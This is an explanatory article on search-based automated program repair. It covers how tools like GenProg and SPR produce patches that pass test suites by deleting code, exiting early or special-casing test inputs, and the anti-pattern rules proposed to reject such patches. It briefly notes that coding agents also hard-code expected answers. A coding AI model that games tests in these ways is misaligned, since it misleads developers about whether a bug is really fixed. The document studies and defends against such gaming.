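# Rules that forbid deletion, early exits and test-specific conditions in search-based program repair

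## How repair by search works and why it produces wrong patches

Automated program repair is the attempt to fix bugs without a human programmer. A repair tool takes a faulty program and a description of correct behaviour, and returns a patch, which is a small set of changes to the code. The description is usually a test suite, a collection of inputs that each come with a check on what the program does with them. At least one test fails because of the bug. The others pass, and they represent the behaviour that the patch must preserve.

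Search-based repair, also called generate-and-validate repair, generates many candidate edits to the faulty program and keeps those that pass the test suite. All the candidate edits that a tool can produce for a given bug make up its repair space. The method requires little extra work from users, since most large software projects already have tests. But a program can pass its tests and still be wrong, and repair tools often produce such programs by deleting the code that the failing test runs through, returning from a function early, or adding a condition that fits only the test inputs. These edits are examples of specification gaming, which means satisfying the stated measure of success without achieving what the measure stands for. In 2016 researchers published rules, called anti-patterns, that reject an edit because of its form even if the edited program passes every test.

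### One repair run

*Staged Program Repair with Condition Synthesis* (Long and Rinard, 2015) traces one run of SPR, a repair tool for C programs, from start to finish on the PHP interpreter. A PHP programmer can create a certain date object from either three arguments or a single string. Creating it from a single null value crashed the interpreter. The fault lay in an `if` statement that distinguished the two kinds of call by the string's length. A null string has length zero, so the interpreter treated the call as the three-argument kind and read an uninitialized variable.

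SPR started with one failing test and 6,974 passing ones. Its first step was fault localization, which ranks the lines of a program by how likely they seem to contain the bug. SPR ran the tests on a copy of the interpreter that logs every statement it executes. The failing test always reached the crashing statement and the passing tests rarely did, so SPR ranked the `if` statement around it near the top.

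One of SPR's templates loosens a condition by turning "if A" into "if A or X", where X is blank. Before looking for an X, SPR checks whether any X could work. It reruns the failing test and forces X to be true or false each time the program reaches it. For this bug, the output was correct once SPR switched the last of these values from false to true. SPR considered 64 edits with a blank condition, and only one passed this check.

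SPR then chose a condition to replace X. It had recorded the values of nearby variables each time the program reached X in the failing and passing tests, and it looked for a simple comparison that separates the failing test from the passing ones. The pointer to the string was never null in the failing test and always null in the passing ones, so X became "the string pointer is not null". SPR put this condition into the interpreter and ran the whole test suite. Every test passed, so SPR stopped searching the repair space, which held about 40,000 candidates. The PHP developers had fixed the bug by testing the pointer instead of the length. The two patches behave identically, so SPR's patch was correct in this case.

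### GenProg, AE and SPR

GenProg, the best-known tool of this kind, is older than SPR and makes much cruder edits, changing whole statements of a C program. According to *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues, 2012), it gives a weight of 1.0 to statements that only failing tests execute, 0.1 to statements that both failing and passing tests execute, and 0 to statements that no test reaches. It picks a statement at random according to these weights, then deletes it, inserts another statement before it, or replaces it, with equal probability.

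GenProg inserts only statements copied from elsewhere in the same program, on the theory that a program with a mistake in one place often handles a similar situation correctly in another. It copies only statements whose variables exist at the destination. A little under a tenth of the edited programs still fail to compile, and GenProg discards them before running any tests.

GenProg uses genetic programming to search for a patch. It keeps a population of candidate patches and scores each by the tests it passes, with the originally failing tests counting double. It then swaps edits between high-scoring candidates and mutates them again, repeating until one candidate passes every test or time runs out. Le Goues and colleagues ran GenProg on 105 bugs from eight open-source programs and reported repairs for 55 of them, at an average cost of $7.32 in rented computing per repair.

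AE is a variant of GenProg without the randomness. In *Leveraging Program Equivalence for Adaptive Program Repair*, Weimer, Fry and Forrest (2013) found that about 99% of GenProg's candidates for a typical bug duplicated the test results of some other candidate. AE therefore tries single deletions and insertions in a deterministic order and skips an edit if a quick analysis shows that it is equivalent to one already tried. It drops a candidate at its first failed test and returns the first candidate that passes every test.

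SPR also stops at the first passing patch, or after 12 hours. Its templates can tighten or loosen a condition, put a new condition around a statement, insert a conditional `return`, initialize memory, or swap one variable or constant for another. It tries changes to existing conditions first. The order matters because SPR never compares the first passing patch with later candidates. Long and Rinard found that SPR's repair space held a correct patch for 19 of 69 bugs, but the correct patch was the first to pass for only 11 of them.

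### Plausible, correct and overfitting patches

A plausible patch passes every test in the suite. It is correct if it also behaves as the developer's own fix does. Otherwise it is called an overfitting patch, by analogy with a statistical model that fits only the data it was trained on. In *Repairing Programs with Semantic Code Search*, Ke, Stolee and colleagues check whether a patch generalizes beyond the tests used to create it by running it on tests withheld from the repair tool.

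A computer can establish plausibility by running the tests, but a person has to judge correctness by reading the patch alongside the developer's fix and deciding whether the two do the same thing. The reference work on the patches of GenProg and AE is *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* by Qi, Long and colleagues (2015). For each patch they judged wrong, they provided a test that the patched program fails. When they had to write a new test, they checked that the developer's version passes it. They acknowledge that correctness can be hard to determine in general, but they found it clear for the bugs they examined.

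Tan, Yoshida and colleagues, who proposed the rules in *Anti-patterns in Search-Based Program Repair* (2016), were stricter and counted a patch as correct only if it was nearly identical to the developer's. They note that this may undercount correct patches, since a bug can have many good fixes.

### How a wrong patch passes

A test suite is an incomplete specification because it specifies the program's behaviour only on the inputs it contains. The function below, an invented example, should subtract a withdrawal from an account and refuse any withdrawal larger than the balance.

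```c
int withdraw(int balance, int amount) {
    if (amount >= balance)     /* bug: should be > */
        return balance;        /* refuse */
    return balance - amount;
}
```

Suppose a withdrawal function has two tests. The first withdraws 30 from 100, expects 70, and passes. The second withdraws 100 from 100 and expects 0, but it fails because the function rejects the withdrawal and returns 100. Only the failing test executes the line `return balance;`, so fault localization gives that line the highest weight. Deleting that line leaves the `if` statement with no effect, and both tests pass. The patched function also allows a withdrawal of 500 from 100, which leaves the account at minus 400, but no test covers that case.

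The right fix is to change `>=` to `>`. GenProg cannot make this change directly because it does not edit expressions within statements. It would have to find a suitable statement elsewhere in the program.

GenProg is also more likely to try a deletion than any particular insertion. After picking a statement, it deletes that statement with probability 1/3. It inserts another statement before it with the same probability, but draws the new statement from *n* eligible ones, so any particular insertion has a probability of only 1/(3*n*). If 500 statements are eligible, the deletion is 500 times as likely as the one insertion that might be right.

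GenProg's developers, Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, knew that a patch could fix a bug by removing needed functionality. Their early 2012 paper, *GenProg*, gives the example of a web server that crashes on a malicious request, where one edit prevents the crash by making the server ignore all requests. To rule out such patches, they added tests of normal service, such as fetching a page, which a server that ignores requests would fail. This protects only the functions that the tests cover. Seven of the paper's 16 patches deleted code, and they inspected these and judged them acceptable. One disabled single-character string replacement in PHP. They defended it because disabling a function is often a legitimate response to a security hole, but conceded that it could do harm in other settings.

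Sometimes a test executes the relevant code but still misses the fault because it has a weak oracle, meaning that the part of the test that decides between pass and fail checks too little. Qi and colleagues found serious cases of this in the benchmark of 105 bugs. For libtiff, a library for image files, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only the exit code, a number that signals whether a program ended normally, so a test could pass even if the image was wrong. Of the 155 patches reported for GenProg on libtiff, 137 produced wrong output on the suite's own inputs.

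The script that ran the PHP tests was itself a PHP program, and GenProg's test harness executed it on the patched interpreter. A patch that broke the interpreter could therefore crash the script too. The harness recorded such a crash as a pass because it read only the upper eight bits of the exit code, which are zero after this kind of crash.

### What the patches turned out to be

Qi and colleagues compared the output of each published patched program with the correct output. Of 414 patches reported for GenProg, 110 were plausible by this standard and 5 were correct. Although the plausible patches looked different, 104 of them had the same effect as deleting one statement or block, or inserting one `return` or `exit`.

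The repair tool Kali makes only three kinds of edit: it forces a condition to be always true or always false, inserts a `return`, or removes a statement. It therefore has fewer than 1,700 candidate patches per bug, while the older tools appear to have tens of thousands. The table gives the developers' counts for Kali, GenProg, AE and RSRepair, a version of GenProg that searches at random.

| Tool | Bugs tried | Bugs with a plausible patch | Bugs with a correct patch | Plausible patches equal to one removal |
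|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 18 | 2 | 104 of 110 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 10 | 2 | 37 of 44 |
| AE | 105 | 27 | 3 | 22 of 27 |
| Kali | 105 | 27 | 3 | all, by design |

A program that can only remove functionality did at least as well as tools built on years of research. Its three correct patches show that removal is sometimes the right fix, but most of the removals did damage. One bug in libtiff was a badly written check against integer overflow. The tools removed the check, which reopened a known security hole that let remote attackers run code. Other patches left programs unable to do ordinary work such as decompressing files. Qi and colleagues describe a common pattern in which the only test that exercises a feature is the one that exposes its bug, so no test fails when the feature is removed.

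Qi and colleagues tried the obvious remedy for wrong patches, which is better tests. They corrected the test scripts, added tests that expose each wrong patch, and reran GenProg on the bugs it had patched incorrectly. It produced 13 new patches for two of the bugs, all of them wrong. After they added two more tests, GenProg produced no patches.

The stronger test suite eliminated the wrong patches but didn't lead the search to correct ones. One likely reason is that GenProg's repair space contained hardly any correct patches. Another is that the score gives the search little guidance. Most of these bugs have a single failing test, so the unrepaired program already passes all the others, and the score can't show partial progress on the failing one.

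SPR has a richer repair space and does better. Long and Rinard report plausible patches for 38 of the 69 genuine bugs in the same benchmark (the other 36 entries are deliberate changes of behaviour) and correct ones for 11, so most of the plausible patches are still wrong. Mechtaev, Yi and Roychoudhury report in *Angelix* that many of SPR's plausible patches also delete functionality. SPR can do this without deleting a line, for example by adding a condition that is always false, so that a branch never runs.

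Tan and colleagues considered it impractical to rely on formal specifications to steer the tools towards correct fixes. But if wrong patches kept taking the same few forms, a tool could recognize them by those forms. They compared the patches that GenProg and SPR had produced for the benchmark with the developers' fixes, and looked for features that the wrong patches shared and the correct ones lacked. They turned these features into the rules.

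## The seven rules and how each is checked

Tan and colleagues derived their rules from a small sample of patches, most of them wrong. GenProg had patched 53 bugs in the benchmark, 50 of them incorrectly, and SPR had patched 40, 28 of them incorrectly. The researchers read every patch by hand to work out why it passed the tests and what was wrong with the incorrect ones.

### Fourteen features, seven rules

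The researchers found 14 features that marked the wrong patches, such as a deleted `return` or an inserted condition that is always false, and merged them into seven rules. The name "anti-pattern" comes from software design, where it means a common solution with clearly harmful consequences.

Several of the rules refer to the control-flow graph (CFG), which maps the paths execution can take through a function. Each node is a block of statements that run one after another, and arrows lead from each block to those that can run next. The table shows how often the features behind each rule appeared in the wrong patches. The counts are calculated from the published percentages, and one patch can have several features.

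| Rule | Features behind it | GenProg (50 wrong patches) | SPR (28 wrong patches) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-delete CFG exit node | deleted `exit`, `return`, `goto` or error code | 14 | 8 |
| Anti-delete control statement | deleted `if` or loop | 17 | 9 |
| Anti-delete single-statement CFG | deleted the only statement in an `if` | 2 | 2 |
| Anti-delete set-before-if | deleted the value that a condition depends on | 2 | 2 |
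| Anti-delete loop-counter update | deleted the update of a loop counter | 1 | 1 |
| Anti-append early exit | inserted `return`, `exit` or `goto` | 2 | 4 |
| Anti-append trivial conditions | inserted a condition that is always true or always false | 0 | 13 |

The most common feature of GenProg's wrong patches was a deleted `if` statement, which appeared in 28% of them. For SPR it was an inserted contradiction, a condition that is always false, at 39%. The tools differ because they make different edits. GenProg can delete statements but can't edit a condition. SPR has no template for plain deletion, but it can disable a statement by putting a false condition around it. This probably also explains why SPR's counts add up to more than 28, since a loop behind a false condition counts as both a deleted loop and a contradiction.

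At least 12 of GenProg's 50 wrong patches had none of the 14 features, because the shares that Tan and colleagues report for each feature add up to only 76%. This contradicts their statement that every wrong patch had at least one feature. The rules would not obviously exclude the patches that had none.

Correct patches almost never had any of the features, whether a tool or a developer wrote them. The exceptions were one PHP bug and one Python bug. For each program, Long and Rinard list one correct repair that simply removes code, and these two repairs are probably the exceptions.

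### The rules against deletion

In the examples below, a minus sign marks a deleted line and a plus sign marks an inserted line. Most of the examples are shortened versions of real patches.

The exit-node rule forbids deleting a `return` statement, a call to `exit`, an assertion (a check that stops the program if some condition is false), or a call to any function with "error" in its name. One of GenProg's patches for libtiff violates it:

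```c
  fprintf(stderr, "%s: Not a PPM file.\n", file);
- exit(-2);
```

This code handles a file in the wrong image format. The patched program still prints the error message but then continues as if the file were valid. Tan and colleagues attribute such patches to weak oracles. If a test relies on the exit status or on an assertion in the program, a patch can pass by deleting the statement that reports the failure. The survey *Program Repair* (2022) likewise states that such a patch probably hides the error without fixing it.

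The rule recognizes error handling by name, which is crude. It does not protect calls to the function in this example, because that function is called `BadPPM`. The written definition also omits `goto`, although deleted `goto` statements were among the features that motivated the rule.

Under the control-statement rule, a patch may not delete an `if`, a `switch` or a loop. GenProg did so in PHP, where it removed the code that examines the result of a call to a user's function:

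```c
  result = call_user_function(...);
- if (result == SUCCESS && value != NULL) {
-     ret = 0;
- } else if (result == FAILURE) {
-     report_error(...);
- }
```

The patched interpreter still makes the call but ignores whether it succeeded. The weakness here is poor test coverage. If the tests exercise only a small part of a program, a whole block of code can look redundant because no test result depends on it.

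A tool that may not delete an `if` could get the same effect by emptying it. The single-statement rule prevents this by forbidding the deletion of a statement that is alone in its block. The feature behind it concerned only `if` statements, but the rule covers any block, as in this libtiff patch:

```c
  fail: {
-     ret = 1;
  }
```

The function jumps to this block when an error occurs, and the value 1 signals the failure to the caller. Without the assignment, the function can fail and still report success. This can also go undetected when test coverage is poor, because only a test that triggers the failure can reveal that it isn't reported.

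A patch can also disable a branch without touching it. The set-before-if rule therefore forbids deleting the assignment of a variable that a later `if` statement uses. GenProg generated this candidate for another libtiff bug:

```c
- tmp = EstimateStripByteCounts(tif, dir, dircount) < 0;
  if (tmp != 0)
      goto bad;
```

The `if` statement remains, but its outcome now depends on whatever value `tmp` held before, and the program no longer calls the function that estimates the sizes. Besides poor coverage, Tan and colleagues name a security risk, because such a patch can mask a vulnerability that the program used to expose. It does this by changing the data flow so that a branch is effectively removed, even though it is still in the source code.

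The loop-counter rule is meant to keep loops from running forever. It compares the variables in the loop's terminating condition with those on the left-hand side of an assignment inside the loop. If the two sets have a variable in common, a patch may not delete the assignment:

```c
  while (x > 5)
-     x--;
```

Without this rule, a tool can spend a whole repair session waiting for one patched program that is stuck in an endless loop. The loop can even count as a repair if the test checks only whether an error appears within a time limit.

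Tan and colleagues describe the rule as an approximation, since guaranteeing termination would need more sophisticated techniques. The rule only compares variables and does not check whether the loop ends. In their own example, it protects an update that increases `x` in a loop that runs while `x` is greater than 5, even though that loop would continue until `x` overflowed.

### The rules against insertion

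The early-exit rule forbids inserting a `return` or `goto` anywhere except after the last statement of a block. SPR's patch for a bug in PHP's handling of strings shows why:

```c
+ if (type != 0)
+     return;
  zend_error(..., "Uninitialized string offset", ...);
```

The function now returns before it can raise the error. In the worst case, a tool inserts a line that checks for the failing test and returns the expected answer, so the program passes without computing it.

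A literal reading of the definition would allow this conditional exit, because the inserted `return` is the last statement in its own block. To reject this patch, the rule must apply to the position of the whole `if` statement, which comes before existing code.

The trivial-condition rule applies to expressions, while the other six apply to statements. It forbids inserting a condition that meets any one of these tests:

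- The condition is a constant, as in `if (0)` or `if (1)`.
- It has the same truth value whatever values its variables take. For example, `x || y || !y` is always true.
- It has the same truth value for all the values that its variables can actually take at that point, according to static analysis, which examines a program without running it. For example, `x || y != 0` is always true if `y` can only hold a nonzero value there.

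SPR produced two patches of this kind for one bug in lighttpd, a web server. They appear here with simpler variable names. One of them added a contradiction:

```c
- if (entry_key != wanted_key)
+ if (entry_key != wanted_key && !(1))
      continue;
```

The original code skips entries whose key does not match. The new condition is never true, so the program skips nothing. The other patch added a tautology, a condition that is always true:

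```c
- if (list_size == 0) {
+ if (list_size == 0 || 1) {
      /* allocate memory for a new, empty list */
  }
```

This block sets up an empty list the first time the program needs one. With the tautology, the program creates a new list every time and loses the old one. Both patches remove functionality although neither deletes a statement.

SPR produces the odd expression `!(1)` because of how it fills in blank conditions. To tighten a condition, it turns "if A" into "if A and not X". It then tries up to 11 sequences of values for X on the failing test, the last of which makes X true every time. Long and Rinard included this last sequence because, in their experience, a faulty `if` takes the wrong branch either in its last few executions or in all of them. If the failing test passes with X always true, and no passing test depends on the branch, the constant 1 fits X perfectly.

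### The checking procedure

The check for the first six rules looks at one edit at a time and needs to know only the kind of edit, the kind of statement and the code around it. In outline:

```
if the edit deletes a statement:
    reject it if the statement is alone in its block
    reject it if the statement is an exit node or a control statement
    reject it if the statement assigns a variable that
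        a later if-statement or the enclosing loop's condition uses
if the edit inserts a statement:
    reject it if the statement is an exit node
        and would not come last in its block
otherwise keep the edit
```

These two cases cover every edit made by AE, the version of GenProg that Tan and colleagues used in their experiments. Weimer and colleagues treat GenProg's third operation, replacement, as a deletion followed by an insertion, so a tool that replaces statements would have to check both.

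The procedure checks the edit, not the resulting program. In *Design of Repair Operators for Automated Program Repair*, Tan (2017) describes the rules as a way to eliminate patches "at the level of program transformations". An early `return` is therefore a reason to reject a patch only if the patch adds it.

The withdrawal function from the previous section tests `amount >= balance` where it should test `amount > balance`. Deleting `return balance;` makes both tests pass, but the statement is alone in its block, so the procedure rejects the edit at once. It also rejects deleting the whole `if`, which is a control statement. A tool could instead copy the last line, `return balance - amount;`, to the top of the function. This also passes both tests and bypasses the balance check, but it puts an exit node before other statements, so the early-exit rule forbids it.

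A tool should apply the procedure after generating an edit and before testing it. Tan and colleagues recommend that tools with a population of candidates, such as the original GenProg, apply it before creating the initial population. Forbidden edits then take up no space in the population and no time for compiling and testing.

The modified version of SPR checks edits at two points because SPR chooses its conditions late. It discards edits that break one of the first six rules as soon as it generates them. Many of the remaining edits still contain a blank condition, so it cannot yet apply the trivial-condition rule to them. SPR fills in the blank later, and the modified version checks each proposed condition just before running the full test suite on the patched program. By then SPR has already run the tests to find out which values the condition should take, so the trivial-condition rule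 can avoid only the last run of the suite, while the other rules avoid all of them.

Running tests takes the most effort in search-based repair. Weimer and colleagues cite early estimates that it accounted for about 60% of GenProg's effort. In their model, the number of test runs depends on how many places in the program look suspicious, how many edits are possible at each, and how many tests the suite contains. The rules reduce the number of edits. For PHP, whose suite has 8,471 tests, rejecting one edit can save thousands of test runs.

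A rule saves less time when it rejects an edit that would have failed quickly, since AE abandons a candidate at its first failed test. The candidates that take longest to test are those that pass most of the suite before failing, and these probably include deletions of rarely executed code. A rule can also make a search longer, because a tool that would have stopped at a forbidden patch has to keep looking.

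The check requires little computation. *Validation of Automatically Generated Patches* (2019) describes it as essentially string matching, except for the rules on loop counters and trivial conditions, which no program can decide in every case. In that work, the filter ran after the repair run and removed forbidden patches from the finished reports. This spares people from reading those patches, but it saves none of the time the tool spent testing them. It also works only with tools that report several patches, because if a tool stops at its first passing patch and the filter removes it, no patch is left.

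### Forbidding bad forms or supplying good ones

Others had already tried to prevent nonsensical patches by imitating human programmers. For *Automatic Patch Generation Learned from Human-Written Patches* (2013), Kim, Nam and colleagues collected 62,656 patches from the history of Eclipse JDT, a set of tools for Java programmers. They used a program to group similar patches, then read the groups to find recurring kinds of fix. The eight most common kinds covered almost 30% of the patches, and they used these to write ten fix templates for a repair tool called PAR.

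Each template is a small editing program with three steps. The template for null pointers, for example, first collects all the object references in a suspicious statement. It then checks whether there are any, and stops if not. Finally, it puts an `if` around the statement so that the statement runs only when none of the references is null. PAR otherwise searches much as GenProg does.

PAR produced patches that passed all the tests for 27 of 119 Java bugs, and GenProg did so for 16. Kim and colleagues also showed people the patches for the five bugs that both tools had patched. On a scale from 1 (best) to 3 (worst), the 68 developers in the study gave PAR's patches an average rank of 1.82, the human-written patches 1.81 and GenProg's 2.36.

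Tan and colleagues had two reasons for not using templates. First, a tool with templates can make only the fixes that its templates describe. PAR's results support this, since it had no template that could make the necessary change for 66 of the 92 bugs it failed on. Second, a patch can overfit the templates just as it can overfit the tests, because the tool makes each repair fit one of its templates.

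Their other reason is that a patch that resembles human work is not necessarily more acceptable to developers. They cite Monperrus (2014), who argued in *A Critical Review of "Automatic Patch Generation Learned from Human-Written Patches"* that repair tools should be free to write code that no human would. He also doubted that the participants in Kim's study could judge correctness, since they did not know the programs, and thought they rated whether a patch looked good instead.

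Monperrus gives an example of two patches that both pass a thorough test suite. One calls a function when `x` equals 2, and the other when `x` is at most 2. If the specification doesn't cover values below 2, neither patch is objectively better. The first changes less of the program's behaviour, while the second treats 2 as a boundary, which such values often are. His research group could not agree on which to prefer.

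This argument also raises a problem for the rules. Monperrus objected that PAR had quietly changed the task from passing the tests to passing the tests and looking good. Tan and colleagues make a similar change by requiring that passing patches also not look bad. Monperrus wanted researchers to work out what makes a test suite good enough to trust, and with such a suite there would be no reason to reject a passing patch for its form. The rules make sense only because real test suites fall short. Tan and colleagues accept this and present the rules as a remedy for incomplete tests.

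The stronger argument for the rules is that a missing rule only lets through wrong patches that would have gotten through anyway, whereas a missing template prevents the tool from making that fix at all. The rules also require no new repair tool, since they can be applied to whatever edits an existing one makes. SPR's templates already include some common human fixes, such as initializing a variable, so adding the rules to SPR combines the two approaches.

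But a badly drawn rule does harm of its own, because it can forbid a correct patch, and the evidence behind the rules is thin. Tan and colleagues had 78 wrong patches from two tools on one benchmark, compared with the tens of thousands of human patches behind PAR. Human programmers also use some of the forbidden forms. Kim and colleagues give this fix from Eclipse as a typical null check:

```java
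+ if (fTextHoverManager == null)
+     return null;
  return fTextHoverManager.getCurrentTextHover();
```

The new `return` comes before the last statement of the block, so the early-exit rule would reject the patch. PAR's null-pointer template produces this form whenever the suspicious statement contains a `return`. Deletion is also an accepted kind of fix. *TBar* (2019), a later study of template-based repair, collected 35 fix patterns, four of which delete code.

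A tool can also rank edits by how likely they are to be correct, instead of forbidding some of them. Prophet, a successor to SPR, searches the same repair space but learns from human patches which candidates to try first. Long and Rinard report that the first patch to pass was correct for 15 of the 19 bugs that had a correct patch in the space, compared with 11 for SPR. Ranking never rules out a correct patch. But Tan and colleagues point out that most bugs have no correct patch in the tool's repair space, and a tool that only ranks candidates can still return a wrong patch for these bugs. A tool with rules can reject every passing candidate and return nothing, which is better in that case.

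### What the rules leave open

Tan and colleagues state that the rules do not establish correctness, so a patch that breaks none of them is still only plausible. They see the rules as mainly useful for giving developers better hints, since a patch in the right place can help someone find the bug even if the patch is wrong. They do not claim that the list is complete. It contains the forms they often saw in bad patches and seldom in good ones.

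The withdrawal function shows how much room remains. The rules block the deletions and the early `return`, and they also stop SPR from adding `&& !(1)` to the condition. But SPR mostly builds its conditions by comparing a variable with a constant, and it could produce this patch:

```c
- if (amount >= balance)
+ if (amount >= balance && !(amount == 100))
      return balance;
```

Both tests pass. The patch deletes nothing and adds no exit, and its new condition is not trivial because it is sometimes true and sometimes false. But anyone can now withdraw 100 from an account that holds 50. The number 100 comes from the failing test and has nothing to do with how a bank account should work.

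## Conditions written to fit the tests

The condition `amount == 100` in the withdrawal function is test-specific, meaning it holds for the test inputs but has no basis in what the program is meant to do. Such a condition is harder to forbid than a deletion or an early exit because many correct patches also compare a variable with a number.

### Returning the expected answer

Tan and colleagues write the worst case, a patch that recognizes a test and returns the expected answer, as `if(test1) return expected-out`. For the withdrawal function, it would look like this:

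```c
+ if (balance == 100 && amount == 100)
+     return 0;
  if (amount >= balance)
      return balance;
```

Programmers call this hard-coding the answer, and coding agents do it too. The early-exit rule rejects this patch because the new `return` comes before existing code. But the rule concerns only the exit, so a patch can keep the test-specific condition and produce the answer in another way. Suppose a test calls a function with the input 5 and expects 17:

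```c
  int result = compute(x);
+ if (x == 5)
+     result = 17;
  return result;
```

This patch deletes nothing, adds no exit, and has a condition that is sometimes true and sometimes false, so it breaks none of the seven rules. A tool could also put `if (x == 5) return 17;` at the end of an existing block, where the early-exit rule allows a `return`.

The tools that Tan and colleagues studied can build few of these patches. GenProg only copies existing statements, so it can't write a test's input into the program. SPR can insert a conditional `return`, but Long and Rinard let it return only constants that already appear in the same function. The withdrawal function contains no constants, so SPR could not make it return 0. SPR also makes only one change per patch, so it can't add an assignment and put a new condition around it.

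SPR can, however, copy an expected answer into a print statement. It treats the printed text as unknown, runs the failing test, and fills in whatever text makes the output match. None of the seven rules is about changing a constant inside an existing statement. Yet this method produced one of SPR's 11 correct first patches, for a PHP bug. If a message should always be the same, the text that one test expects is right for every input.

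### How SPR fits a condition

Most of SPR's test-specific conditions come from the step that fills in the blank condition X. By then, SPR has recorded the values X should take and the values of nearby variables at the same moments. In the passing tests, X should always be false, since that leaves the program's behaviour unchanged.

SPR then lists every condition of the form "variable equals constant" or "variable does not equal constant", using values from the recorded runs as the constants. It also considers conditions that already exist nearby in the code. If the program reaches X *n* times, *rᵢ* is the value X should have the *i*-th time, and *sᵢ* holds the values of the variables at that moment, the score of a condition *c* is

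score(*c*) = the number of *i* from 1 to *n* for which *c*(*sᵢ*) = *rᵢ*.

SPR runs the full test suite on the 20 highest-scoring conditions in turn until one passes. The score measures only how well a condition separates the recorded cases, regardless of what the variable stands for or why the constant might matter.

SPR would turn the withdrawal function's condition into `amount >= balance && !X`. C evaluates the second half of an "and" only if the first half is true, so the passing test, which withdraws 30 from 100, never reaches X. The only record comes from the failing test, where both variables are 100 and X should be true. The conditions `amount == 100` and `balance == 100` both get a perfect score and produce patches that pass. With the second one, anyone whose balance is exactly 100 can withdraw any amount.

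The right choice for X is `amount == balance`, but the standard version of SPR does not compare two variables. Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation Systems*, tried a version that does and that also uses "less than" and "greater than". On 11 bugs from programs other than PHP, the number of plausible patches that SPR found in 12 hours rose from 2,558 to 10,823, while the number of correct ones fell from 8 to 6. The added comparisons gave SPR many more ways to fit the same few records, and testing them used up some of the 12 hours.

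### Liu's four rules

Tan and colleagues have no rule against test-specific conditions. Liu proposed one the same year in a University of Waterloo master's thesis, *Anti-Patterns for Automatic Program Repairs* (2016). Liu compared all of SPR's published patches and more than fifty of GenProg's with the developers' fixes, and kept only patterns that seemed to occur in overfitting patches and not in correct ones. Liu left out other common patterns because they might also reject correct patches. The thesis has three rules that reject patches and one that reorders them, all designed for SPR.

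Liu's rule rejects trivial conditions, which it recognizes by fixed forms such as `|| (1)`, `&& !(1)` and `a || !a`. Liu writes that the rule from Tan and colleagues covers only the forms with a constant. But Liu's rule is narrower than the one Tan and colleagues define in their paper, because it doesn't analyse what values a variable can take.

Another rule forbids adding a `return`. Liu enforced it by changing SPR to stop generating such patches. This rule is stricter than the early-exit rule, but it allows other exits. Liu thought the early-exit rule would reject a correct PHP patch that adds a conditional `break`, although the published definition names only `return` and `goto`.

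The rule against test-specific conditions rejects comparisons with an "unusual" number. Liu's program collects every integer defined in the patched file and all its header files, which hold definitions shared between files. It rejects the patch if SPR adds a comparison with any other number.

The last rule only reorders patches. SPR often produces a group of patches that change the same place with the same template and differ only in what fills the template's blank. Within such a group, Liu moves a patch forward if its added comparison uses a variable that the original condition already contains. This is milder than rejection because a correct patch that the rule ranks too low is still available.

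### The numbers 7 and 2

Liu illustrates the rule about numbers with a bug in fbc, a compiler for the BASIC language. The faulty function copies part of one string over another. If a caller asks it to copy zero characters, it treats the zero as a missing length and copies the whole source string. SPR's correct patch, shortened here, skips the copying in that case:

```c
- if (start > 0 && start <= dst_len) {
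+ if (start > 0 && start <= dst_len && !(len == 0)) {
      if (len < 1 || len > src_len)
          len = src_len;
      /* copy len characters */
  }
```

SPR also found an overfitting patch in an earlier part of the function, which returns at once if the destination string is missing or empty:

```c
- if (dst == NULL || dst->data == NULL || is_empty(dst))
+ if (dst == NULL || dst->data == NULL || is_empty(dst) || dst->len == 7)
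      return;
```

In the failing test, the destination string happened to have seven characters, and the correct output was the unchanged string. The patched function therefore passes by leaving every string of length 7 unchanged. Neither the file nor its headers define the number 7, so Liu's rule rejects the patch. The correct patch also compares a variable with a constant, but the constant is 0, and the rule keeps that patch.

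A bug in libtiff, labelled d13be72c, shows why the rule can't simply forbid new numbers in conditions. An image in the TIFF format consists of horizontal strips. The library compares the recorded sizes of the first two strips in an uncompressed image, and if they differ, it assumes that the record is wrong and estimates the sizes itself. The original code did this for any image with more than one strip. The developers changed "more than 1" to "more than 2", and SPR found an equivalent patch:

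```c
- if (nstrips > 1 && uncompressed && size[0] != size[1]) {
+ if (nstrips > 1 && uncompressed && size[0] != size[1]
+     && !(nstrips == 2)) {
      /* warn, then estimate the sizes */
  }
```

The file format gives a reason for the condition `nstrips == 2`, although it looks as suspicious as `dst->len == 7`. It excludes one particular value, which occurs in the failing tests. DuPont's *Strip*, a reference page on the format, explains that the last strip may contain fewer rows if the image's height is not a multiple of the rows per strip. AWare Systems' *TIFF Tag RowsPerStrip* gives the number of strips as the height divided by the rows per strip, rounded up. An image with 100 rows and 64 rows per strip therefore has two strips, of 64 and 36 rows, and their sizes should differ. In an image with three or more strips, the first two are both full, so a difference between them suggests an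 error.

Liu's program accepts the 2 without this reasoning, because the code already defines that number somewhere, possibly for a purpose unrelated to strips. Most large programs define the small integers, so the rule mainly catches unusual values such as 7. It would reject `amount == 100` in the withdrawal function unless a header contained a line such as `#define MAX_USERS 100`.

For the same libtiff bug, SPR also found an overfitting patch that adds `!(subifd == 0)`. The rule about numbers doesn't help here because 0 is too common. The reordering rule does help, because the original condition already contains `nstrips` but not the field `subifd`.

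That preference for familiar variables also fails in some cases. Both overfitting conditions for the withdrawal function use variables from the original condition, so reordering can't demote them. In the fbc example, the overfitting patch reuses the length of the destination string, which the original condition checks, while the correct patch adds a new variable, `len`. The rule does no harm there only because the two patches change different places and so belong to different groups.

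### What the thesis measured

Liu tested the rules on nine entries from the benchmark that GenProg's developers had assembled. For each one, SPR could produce a correct patch, but at least one overfitting patch came first. Liu let SPR continue past its first passing patch until it reached the correct one, then counted the overfitting patches ahead of it. This was meant to represent a developer who reads the patches in order and stops at the first correct one. SPR produced 915 patches in total, nine of them correct.

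The table shows how many overfitting patches come before the correct one with and without the rules, and how many each of the three patch-rejecting rules removed.

| Bug | Without rules | With rules | Reduction | Trivial condition | Added `return` | Unusual number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHP 308262 | 3 | 1 | 66.7% | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| PHP 309111 | 2 | 1 | 50.0% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| PHP 309688 | 101 | 97 | 4.0% | 2 | 0 | 2 |
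| PHP 310011 | 51 | 27 | 47.1% | 1 | 3 | 20 |
| libtiff 5b02179 | 209 | 163 | 22.0% | 22 | 15 | 9 |
| libtiff d13be72c | 14 | 0 | 100% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| fbc 5458 | 13 | 7 | 46.2% | 0 | 0 | 6 |
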